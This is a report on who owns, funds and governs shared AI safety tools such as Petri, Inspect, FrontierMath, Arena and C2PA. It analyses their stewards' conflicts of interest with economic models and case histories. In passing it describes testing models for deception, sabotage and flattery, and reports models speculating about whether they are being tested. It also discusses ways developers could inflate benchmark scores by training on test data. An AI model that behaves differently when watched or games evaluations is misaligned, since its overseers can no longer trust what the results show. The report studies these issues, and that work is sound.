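# AI companies as stewards of shared safety infrastructure: conflicts of interest, precedents and governance options

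## What is shared AI safety infrastructure, and who runs it?

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of the tests, provenance systems, incident records and related standards that competing AI developers rely on. Developers use it to check whether a model deceives people or helps with dangerous requests, to label AI-generated images, and to learn from accidents at other firms. Regulators, journalists and customers look at the same results. Some of these tools belong to governments or charities. Others belong to AI companies or depend on their funding, so a company can end up running a tool its rivals need.

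The steward of a shared tool or standard is the organisation that decides how it changes, who may use it and on what terms. The steward is often also the legal owner, but not always. For example, a charity may run a test whose questions belong to the company that paid for them.

A tool becomes infrastructure when outsiders come to depend on it. Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, quickly became infrastructure in this sense. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built it for its own work and released the code in May 2024. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR, an independent evaluator, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Neither group could now drop it without rebuilding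 much of its work.

### Tests, provenance systems and incident records

An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with software to run and score them, that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched one called Petri in October 2025 to look for tendencies such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says that an "auditor" model simulates a scenario for the model under test, and a "judge" model then scores the transcript for bad behaviour. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, so a government assessed that risk partly with software that a model developer had written.

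Provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. If someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded street, the generator's maker can attach a signed record to the file, naming the software used. A newspaper's picture desk can then check the signature before it prints the image. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, writes the standard for these records. A screenshot of the image usually won't include the record. Google's SynthID instead places a watermark in the image itself, a hidden signal that a matching detector can find.

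An incident database is an organised record of harms or near-harms involving AI systems. A September 2026 entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page describes an AI medical scribe, software that writes up appointments, which reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record. Other projects build on entries like this one. An incident tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, publishes severity ratings for each incident in thirteen categories of harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* says the ratings come from a language-model system that Arcola AI built and runs. The tracker's makers warn that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary. Any gap in the database also carries over into the tracker's figures.

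### What a steward can control

Different organisations can control different aspects of one tool. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what a test measures and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

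Adan and colleagues applied this division to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record contains no sign that Kenya ran any model. Among the cases coded, none of the evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority had more than partial independence. Twelve projects make a small sample, and published documents may leave out some of the work. But the cases show that an organisation can write much of a test without being able to run it.

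For shared safety tools in general, six kinds of control matter:

- The written specification defines what a product must do to conform, for example which facts a provenance record must contain. Whoever edits it can create work for every company that follows it.
- The code may carry an open licence. Anyone can then read it, copy it and start a fork, an independent continuation of the software from a copy of its code. The steward still chooses which changes enter the version that most people install.
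- A hosted service runs on the steward's own computers. The steward can charge for it, turn users away or shut it down, and a user who has no copy of the software has little recourse.
- Secret data keeps some tools working. A test maker may need a holdout set, meaning questions or answers kept from developers so that a good score cannot come from having seen them. A watermark detector may depend on a secret key, because someone who had the key could forge the mark or learn to remove it. Full openness would ruin these tools, so somebody has to hold the secret.
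- A trust list names the certificate issuers whose signatures checking software accepts by default. A camera maker can follow a provenance standard to the letter and still produce pictures that the software marks as unrecognised, if its issuer is missing from the list. A certification mark gives its owner similar power.
- Money decides whether anyone maintains the tool at all, and the terms of the money matter as much as the amount.

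On that last point, Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the giver cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free credits from a cloud or model provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

Even heavily used tools can be short of money. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests for Inspect, has a separate steward, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. The Inspect Evals team asked for $50,000 in bridge funding on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, and named AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, among the collection's users.

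Promptfoo, a tool developers use to attack and test their own AI applications before release, has open code but is owned by an AI company. Its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the code, and the tests run on the user's own machine and work with any company's models. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company behind the tool, and by April Promptfoo was described on its code repository as "now part of OpenAI". The same page lists Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, among the users.

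In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the software open and to continue supporting many providers' models. The MIT licence does not oblige OpenAI to keep either promise, but it gives a dissatisfied rival the right to fork the existing code. The rival would then need its own maintainers for a product that 23 people had built and 130,000 developers were using each month.

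### Who owns, pays for and governs the main systems

The table is current as of late 2026. "Decides" refers to the body that makes the final decision on changes, though it may take advice or code from many others.

| System | Owner or host | Main sources of money | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo (application tests) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Petri (behaviour tests) | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit; Anthropic until May 2026 | Anthropic for the first versions; Meridian Labs now runs development | Meridian Labs |
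| Inspect (testing framework) | UK AISI, with Meridian Labs closely involved | UK government | UK AISI and the maintainers |
| FrontierMath (mathematics test) | Epoch AI runs it; OpenAI owns the core problems it commissioned | OpenAI for the original test; charitable grants for later work | Epoch AI |
| LMArena, now Arena (public ranking) | Arena Intelligence, Inc. | Investors and fees for evaluations | The company |
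| AILuminate (safety benchmark) | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Members and sponsors | MLCommons |
| C2PA (provenance standard) | A project of the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation family | Member companies | A steering committee of member companies |
| SynthID (watermark) | Google | Google | Google |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Grants; corporate sponsors since January 2026 | The Collaborative |

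A single AI developer fully owns only two of the nine systems, Promptfoo and SynthID. Developers influence five more without fully owning them. Anthropic wrote Petri, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks, and AI companies are members of MLCommons and C2PA.

Public descriptions of Inspect differ on whose project it is. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, credits the institute as its creator, and UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released in May 2026, still names the institute as author. Anthropic, however, counts Inspect among the tools of Meridian Labs. The overlap in people probably explains the difference. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is now a founder at Meridian, and UK AISI credits Meridian with several extensions, including tools for analysing transcripts and drawing charts. More than 240 people have contributed code to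 the main package. Most likely, AISI keeps formal authorship while Meridian supplies much of the expertise. If so, the government's budget only partly shows who steers the project.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, developed with OpenAI's money. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists OpenAI again in 2026, for an audit of the FrontierMath data and for work on a related set of unsolved problems. It also lists Google DeepMind as paying for an evaluation of its own mathematics system on FrontierMath. Epoch AI also receives gifts much larger than these contracts, including $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. A developer can therefore provide a large share of the funding for one test even if it provides only a small share of the evaluator's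 total budget.

Arena has changed more than any other system in the table. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website compare answers from language models without knowing which company made each model, and Arena ranks the models by their votes. Preqin's *Arena* profile dates the present company to 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, which is recent income scaled up to a full year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reported that by October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion and had put in another $200 million. Investors in that round included the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, which both sell AI products. Arena also released an Alignment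 Index, which measures how far AI departs from human values in real use, and so moved from ranking popularity into safety testing.

The AI Incident Database has far less funding. Its known grants include $100,000 from Open Philanthropy and $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation, which Cause IQ, a directory of US nonprofits, recorded in 2023. In January 2026, Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risk, announced that it would lead the first group of corporate sponsors (Trustible, 2026). It planned to feed the incident data into its own product. A staging copy of the database's appeal for sponsors lists "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to data among the benefits. These sponsors sell compliance tools, so they have their own interests in the database, but not the same ones as a model developer who would prefer certain incidents to go unrecorded.

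### Conflict of interest and misuse

A steward has a conflict of interest when it could gain by running the shared tool in a way that is worse for others. Having a conflict does not mean the steward has done anything wrong. Misuse is an act by the steward, such as changing the scoring to suit its own product, using secret answers in training, or keeping a competitor off a trust list for no technical reason. A contract or a list of shareholders is usually enough to establish a conflict, but proving misuse requires evidence of the act.

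Petri's first results illustrate the difference. In 2025, Anthropic ran the new test on leading models and found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk score, just below that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it had written the test, chosen the scenarios and published the ranking, but nothing in the results proves that it biased them. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 3, was among the worst on at least one measure, a result that a company trying to flatter itself might have avoided. Anthropic also called the results "very provisional", noted that the test covered only 111 scenarios, and warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison.

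Such a test can also favour its maker unintentionally. A company's researchers know best the faults they have already looked for in their own models, and they may write scenarios around those faults after training has reduced them. The company's models would then score better than they should, and outsiders could not tell from the score whether the bias was deliberate.

Conflicts of interest therefore do harm even when the steward behaves well. When Petri moved to Meridian Labs, IT Brief New Zealand reported that developers, regulators and outside researchers argue that trust in a result depends partly on whether people see the method as independent of the companies being tested. But LMArena, a commercial steward, argued when it became a company that neutrality and community trust would "always be essential to the success of our business". This argument has some force, since a ranking that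 nobody believes is worth little to customers, but it is strongest when users can detect bias.

How easily a sceptic can check the results depends on which parts of the tool are open. Anyone can download Petri, swap in a different judge model, add scenarios and see whether Claude keeps its ranking. If a test relies on secret questions, the sceptic has to trust whoever holds them or persuade the steward to allow an outside audit.

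## What can a firm gain from running a tool its competitors depend on?

A company can gain from a shared safety tool without hurting anyone. It needs good tests for its own models, and it loses little if competitors run the same tests. But controlling the tool also gives the company chances to gain at its competitors' expense.

### The case for company stewardship

One member of a group will sometimes pay for something that everyone in the group can use. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the shared good to cover its full cost alone. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and is worth $3 million to the largest AI developer and $500,000 to each of four smaller ones. The largest developer gains a net $1 million even if nobody else contributes, so it builds the test without waiting for a joint decision or shared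 funding. Olson expected this most often in small groups whose members differ greatly in size, and the leading AI developers are such a group.

Petri, the behaviour test that Anthropic wrote, fits the pattern. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so the company needed such a tool anyway. It also improved the tool quickly. Three months after the launch, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and a filter that catches unrealistic moves by the auditor model before the tested model sees them. The filter and rewritten scenarios together led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested. A third version followed in May 2026, with an add-on that can run tests inside the instructions and software of a real product. A developer already has these for its own models, while an outside tester may have to ask for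 them.

Google's Perspective API is a larger example. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. It scores text for "toxicity", roughly how likely the text is to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, criticise the tool severely, but they also record what Google's money made possible. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and it covered 18 languages. It beat academic hate-speech models in real-world tests, although it still performed poorly. Without a company to provide it, a tool like this may not exist at all. Universities had the technical means to build an alternative, but Hartmann and colleagues think they failed to do so because their field gives researchers little credit for maintaining infrastructure.

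Olson also noticed that the largest member of a group tends to pay a disproportionate share for a shared good, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A developer that funds a test for the whole industry gets only part of the benefit, and it stops spending when another dollar would return less than a dollar to it. By this reasoning, companies usually invest too little in the tools they steward, and they invest at all because they get some private benefit.

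### Why competitors adopt the tool

Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate their models. Part of its appeal was that it was free, while Amazon charged for each image its competing moderation tool analysed.

Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington compiled RealToxicityPrompts, a set of half-sentences meant to provoke language models into saying something offensive. Developers fed these to their models and sent the completions to Perspective for scoring. A developer also had to use Perspective if it wanted to compare its results with everyone else's. Each new user therefore made Perspective more useful to the next one, which economists call a network effect.

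Network effects also keep users from leaving. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that the first users to adopt a new standard bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. This can lead to "excess inertia", in which users stay with an old standard even though switching would benefit them as a group. In AI testing, each developer has a reason to wait for others to adopt a better toxicity test, because the first to switch could no longer compare its results with any competitor's, while the last would lose almost nothing.

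Regulation can speed up adoption of a shared tool because a company facing a new duty has little time to build its own. Perspective appeared in 2017, the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. SynthID, Google's watermark, may be benefiting from similar pressure. OpenAI added it to its images in May 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* described this as the first use in a major rival's output. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. The timing doesn't prove that European rules drove these choices, but a developer that must label its output has good reason to adopt a watermark that already works.

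### How a steward could abuse its position

The companies that share a safety test also compete for customers. Olson distinguished "inclusive" groups, which welcome new members because more people can share the cost, from "exclusive" groups, which want fewer members because each one takes sales from the rest. He pointed out that the same firms can form both. AI developers are an inclusive group when they want a good safety test and an exclusive group when they sell models. A steward can use its role in running the test to improve its position in the market, in at least seven ways. The examples from Google and Anthropic show opportunities for misuse, not proven misuse.

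#### Choosing what to measure

A steward can fill a test with problems that its own models handle well. In the *Petri 2.0* results, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best overall, but OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic actions that nobody had requested. A steward that wanted a different ranking could add or remove scenarios about such actions. Anthropic acknowledged that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary.

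Anthropic did limit one source of bias by using both a Claude model and an OpenAI model as auditors and having models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge every transcript. Each tested model received 1,086 scores. A mixed panel can dilute a judge's preference for its own maker's style, but it can't correct for scenarios missing from the test.

#### Seeing tests and changes early

If a steward's developers know next year's test questions, they can train their models on them. Even the list of topics would help, because it would show which faults to fix first.

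Changes in scoring give the steward a similar advantage. Google retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that re-scored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version of the tool. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of "toxic" prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used ranking. A steward that knew of such a change in advance could time a product launch around it, while its competitors would see only an unexplained shift in their results.

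#### Seeing competitors' data

A developer that scores an unreleased model with a hosted tool sends the model's output to the steward's computers. The steward could learn that a new model exists, which languages it covers and where it performs badly. Firms can also reveal information through standards committees. Firms interviewed for *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) said that identifying their relevant patents would reveal their technological plans to competitors.

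Software that runs on the user's own machine reduces this risk but may not remove it. A developer that runs Petri with Claude as the judge still sends its transcripts to Anthropic, or to a cloud company that hosts Claude.

#### Favouring its own products

A steward can give its own teams faster access, larger quotas or quicker certification. Jigsaw required researchers to apply for access to Perspective, and outsiders found the criteria unclear. A steward can also send the tool's users to another of its products. According to EBU Spotlight, Google offers its SynthID detection dashboard to early testers and fact-checking journalists, while everyone else can upload a file to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask about it. This brings Google visitors even if the detector treats every company's images equally.

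An older industry offers a harsher example. *Exclusion and Antitrust* (1987) recounts the allegation that the aluminium producer Alcoa paid electric utilities under contract to withhold power from its rivals, so that their metal would be more expensive to make. Alcoa didn't buy any electricity under these contracts.

#### Publishing selectively

Suppose five developers have equally safe models, and one of them, the steward, scores all five models on ten independent measures. By luck, the steward has a one-in-five chance of leading on each measure and an 89% chance of leading on at least one. If it publishes only a measure on which it leads, the announcement can be accurate and still give the false impression that the steward's model is safer.

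Google handled Perspective better than this. Its researchers reported that the tool had rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and its Jigsaw unit then ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues call such openness rare among commercial providers, and warn that Perspective may look worse than closed competitors simply because outsiders know more about it.

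#### Setting a bar it already meets

Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises every firm's costs, including its own. The firm profits if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its average cost. For example, suppose a developer has a million subscribers and its models already pass a proposed safety test. The test would add $1 a year to its cost per subscriber and $5 to its competitors'. If the competitors then raised their prices, and the developer could charge $3 more a year without losing subscribers, it would earn an extra $2 million a year.

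This strategy has advantages over selling below cost to drive competitors out. The firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it profits even if every competitor survives. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a method that may cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

Early models of this strategy dealt with costs that grow with output. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, looks at fixed costs, which are a better match for safety testing. A $2 million evaluation costs $2 per customer for a company with a million customers and two cents per customer for a company with 100 million. The higher cost per customer may lead the smaller company to leave the market or never enter it.

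A demanding standard can still be a good one. Salop and Scheffman note that customers may be better off at a higher price if the rule makes them value the product more, and safer AI models could have that effect. Higher costs for competitors are therefore weak evidence of abuse. It is stronger evidence if the standard requires the steward's own technique when a competitor's would work equally well. Some stewards also don't want heavier rules. When Google signed the European code, Massin complained that more regulatory complexity could harm competitiveness and that overlapping labels could confuse the public.

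#### Neglecting or withdrawing the tool

A steward may fix the faults that affect its own products and leave the rest. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Nobody has shown that commercial priorities caused the gap, but users who depended on the Hindi scores couldn't fix the model themselves.

The steward can also shut the tool down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help to users who need to move. Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen and its own mission has changed. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements in those papers or add a new model to an old ranking. The researchers saved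 scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but this archive can't be used to score new text.

Olson's reasoning explains why this can happen without ill will. In the earlier example, suppose the test's value to the largest developer falls from $3 million to $1 million. The five companies together still value the test at $3 million, more than its $2 million cost, but no single company will now pay for it. The companies have to organise a replacement together, and they may learn this only when they see the closure notice.

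### When does tilting the tool pay?

In a simple model, a steward gains *G* from tilting a tool (running it in a way that favours itself), users detect the tilt with probability *p*, and the steward loses *L* if they then leave. On average, tilting is profitable when *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. The numbers below are illustrative, with money in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *G* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does tilting pay? |
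|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users can leave easily | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | No |
| Users are locked in | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Locked in, with an outside audit | 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | No |
| Locked in, with a $20 million penalty | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | No |
| Locked in, but the steward gives up control of scoring | 4 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | No |

Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a tool once others depend on it. It lowers *L* because users who discover a tilt may stay anyway. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer describe how competition between incompatible networks can begin unpredictably and then "tip" to a single winner, after which new entrants struggle. If users expect everyone to stay, the established firm then has little reason to offer them a better deal.

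Perspective's history suggests that such loyalty can survive serious faults. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, the tool's best score for detecting incivility was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers kept using it after its problems were well known. Perspective was always free, which may have deepened the dependence. Farrell and Saloner found that even temporary price cuts can permanently keep a new competitor out. Free access could have had this effect even if Google didn't intend it.

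An outside audit can raise *p*, but how much depends on what the auditor can see. For example, outsiders could measure Perspective's tendency to flag African-American English, but they couldn't trace the cause because Google hadn't documented who labelled the training data or what text they labelled. If a steward deliberately biased such a tool, users might notice the bias and still accept that it was an honest mistake. Access to training records, earlier versions and the reasons for changes would raise *p* more than another set of scores would.

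Penalties raise *L*, and so do measures that make it easier for users to leave, such as published data formats or code they can fork. Separating the tool from the company's other business lowers *G*. For instance, a steward that can't see unpublished questions can't pass them on to its model developers.

The model assumes that the steward cares only about money, but many of the people who build safety tests care a great deal about safety. *L* also includes only the steward's own loss. If a tilted test lets a dangerous AI system through, most of the harm falls on other people, so even a steward that calculates correctly may run risks that the public would reject.

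An audit does not help against withdrawal, because everyone notices when a tool closes and *p* is already 1. The steward closes the tool once the saving exceeds what it would still lose by leaving. A duty to give long notice, or to hand over the code and data, would protect users better. A handover is possible, as Meta showed in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the industry consortium MLCommons.

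### Is reputation enough of a check?

Defenders of company stewardship can reply, as LMArena did, that a steward's own success depends on users' trust. Anthropic's decision to give Petri to Meridian Labs supports this argument. No regulator ordered the move, which Anthropic said would help people see Petri's results as neutral and credible. The company apparently valued that credibility more than continued control.

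The economics of certification explains why a company might make such a choice. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes a sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, that must persuade users to adopt it and can choose a friendly certifier or a tough one. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval persuades more users.

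In Chiao and colleagues' simple form of the model, the technology is worth *a* + *b* + *c* to users, where *a* is its known strength, *b* is hidden quality that the certifier can discover, and *c* is the value of any concessions, such as free licences. The certifier approves the technology if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A friendly certifier has a high *α*, so it approves some technologies that are bad for users.

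Suppose, for example, that *a* and *c* are zero, *π* is 4, and *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. A tough certifier with an *α* of zero approves half of all technologies, and those are worth 5 to users on average. A friendly certifier with an *α* of 2 approves 90%, but their average value is only 1. If the known strength *a* falls to −3, the average value of the technologies the friendly certifier approves becomes negative, so its approval no longer persuades anyone, while the tough certifier's approval still does.

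A sponsor therefore needs a strict judge if its case is weak, but can use a lenient one if users already trust it. For AI, this means reputation constrains an unknown developer more than a famous one. A market leader can publish flattering results from its own test and lose few customers, because most of them trusted it before they saw the score.

The model also assumes that sponsors can choose among many certifiers and that users know how friendly each one is to sponsors. Chiao and colleagues tested the role of choice with data on nearly 60 standards bodies. As the theory predicts, bodies that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, but this link was considerably stronger in fields with many standards bodies than in fields with few. The situation of a safety tool that has become the industry's only common reference point is closer to that of a field with few bodies, and the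 tool's users have little choice even if they understand its bias.

Reputation best discourages a steward from biasing a tool in its own favour when users can check the results themselves and switch to an alternative, and when the steward expects to earn more from future trust than from biasing the tool once. Petri largely met these conditions even under Anthropic, since a sceptic could rerun the tests with another judge model. Perspective met few of them, because Google kept the model private and no alternative had the same standing.

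The steward's incentives also depend on what else it sells. A large AI developer earns far more from its models than the goodwill it might lose over a safety tool is worth. A company that sells only evaluations would lose its whole business if nobody believed them, but it must also please its paying customers. Credit rating agencies had just as much reputation to protect, yet they gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

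## What has happened when AI companies own or fund the tests?

AI developers have commissioned, bought or invested in several widely used tests since 2024. Each deal created a conflict of interest, and some gave the developer access or data that its competitors lacked, whether or not it used them. Proof of misuse is rare. The strongest example involves Meta, which entered a specially tuned model in a ranking it didn't run.

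### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath math test in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the test, and Epoch AI disclosed the funding at about the same time. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

Critics complained, and in January 2025 Epoch AI explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

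- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the funder. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

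OpenAI was responsible for the lack of public disclosure, but the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more.

The late disclosure mattered because nobody outside OpenAI could check the o3 score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported it accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). Even a developer that keeps such a promise can still raise a model's score by using the problems to choose between versions of it.

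Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they took part, and to publish sponsorship and data-access agreements. Its later score reports state which problems OpenAI can see. For example, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test, and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, with their solutions.

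If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the others. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and part of the test | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
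| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not received. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro and concluded that neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against large-scale memorisation, but the check could miss a real advantage of ten percentage points. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, chance alone can produce a gap of about 15 points. The held-out problems might also be easier or harder than the rest. Comparing the gap for OpenAI's model with the gap for a competitor's model, whose maker had seen neither group of problems, would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of privileged access.

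Holding out problems also has limits, because testing a company's model can require sending the problems to that company. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so it had to send the Tier 4 problems to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI still didn't receive the solutions, and producing those is harder than copying the questions.

Independent testing matters even when nobody has cheated. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11%. A developer can get a higher score by giving the model more computing time or better software, or by testing it on a different selection of problems. A reader who sees only the developer's score can't tell which of these, if any, raised it.

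#### What the audit found

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI paid for an audit of the data that year. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors had therefore made models look weaker than they were, without clearly favouring one company.

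But they may have given OpenAI another advantage. For 19 months, OpenAI could study most of the questions and solutions and find out which of its models' failures were caused by flaws in the test. Its competitors could see only a few public examples.

OpenAI's privileged access to FrontierMath didn't keep it ahead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI later claimed 98% for its next generation, a score that leaves little room to distinguish the best models.

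The original deal gave OpenAI an advantage, and Epoch AI could not yet check the o3 score when OpenAI announced it. There is no proof that OpenAI misused the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but this goes too far, since Epoch AI's later comparisons give outsiders real information about OpenAI's models.

### LMArena

No AI developer owns LMArena, now called Arena, but developers pay it for evaluations. Visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each AI model a strength *π* and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at *π<sub>i</sub>* / (*π<sub>i</sub>* + *π<sub>j</sub>*). For example, a model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The method can compare two models without a direct matchup,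 provided that they share opponents and that the results are an unbiased sample.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices broke these conditions. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and traced anonymous models to their makers. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, so they had a conflict of interest too. They disclosed it and said the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models.

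#### Private tests and user data

Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten private versions on the main ranking during the study period, while Reka, a small start-up, had one. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories. A developer could see the results, withdraw the weaker versions and publish a score only for the model it released.

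Each battle also gives the competing developers a real user's question, which they can study or use in training. Google received an estimated 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, or 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley.

Several practices contributed to the gap. Companies that tested more private versions got more battles, and Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Developers that served their models through their own interfaces saw every prompt sent to those models, while developers that relied on an outside host could request only 20% of the data involving theirs. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only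 47 as retired, and open models were more likely to be removed this way.

To estimate how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model with the same training budget, varying the share of training data that came from Arena. They then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the versions' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

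| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena's data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-style questions, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Repetition may explain part of the gain, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

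#### Why the best of many scores is too high

A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so a developer that tests many versions and publishes the highest score is selecting partly for luck.

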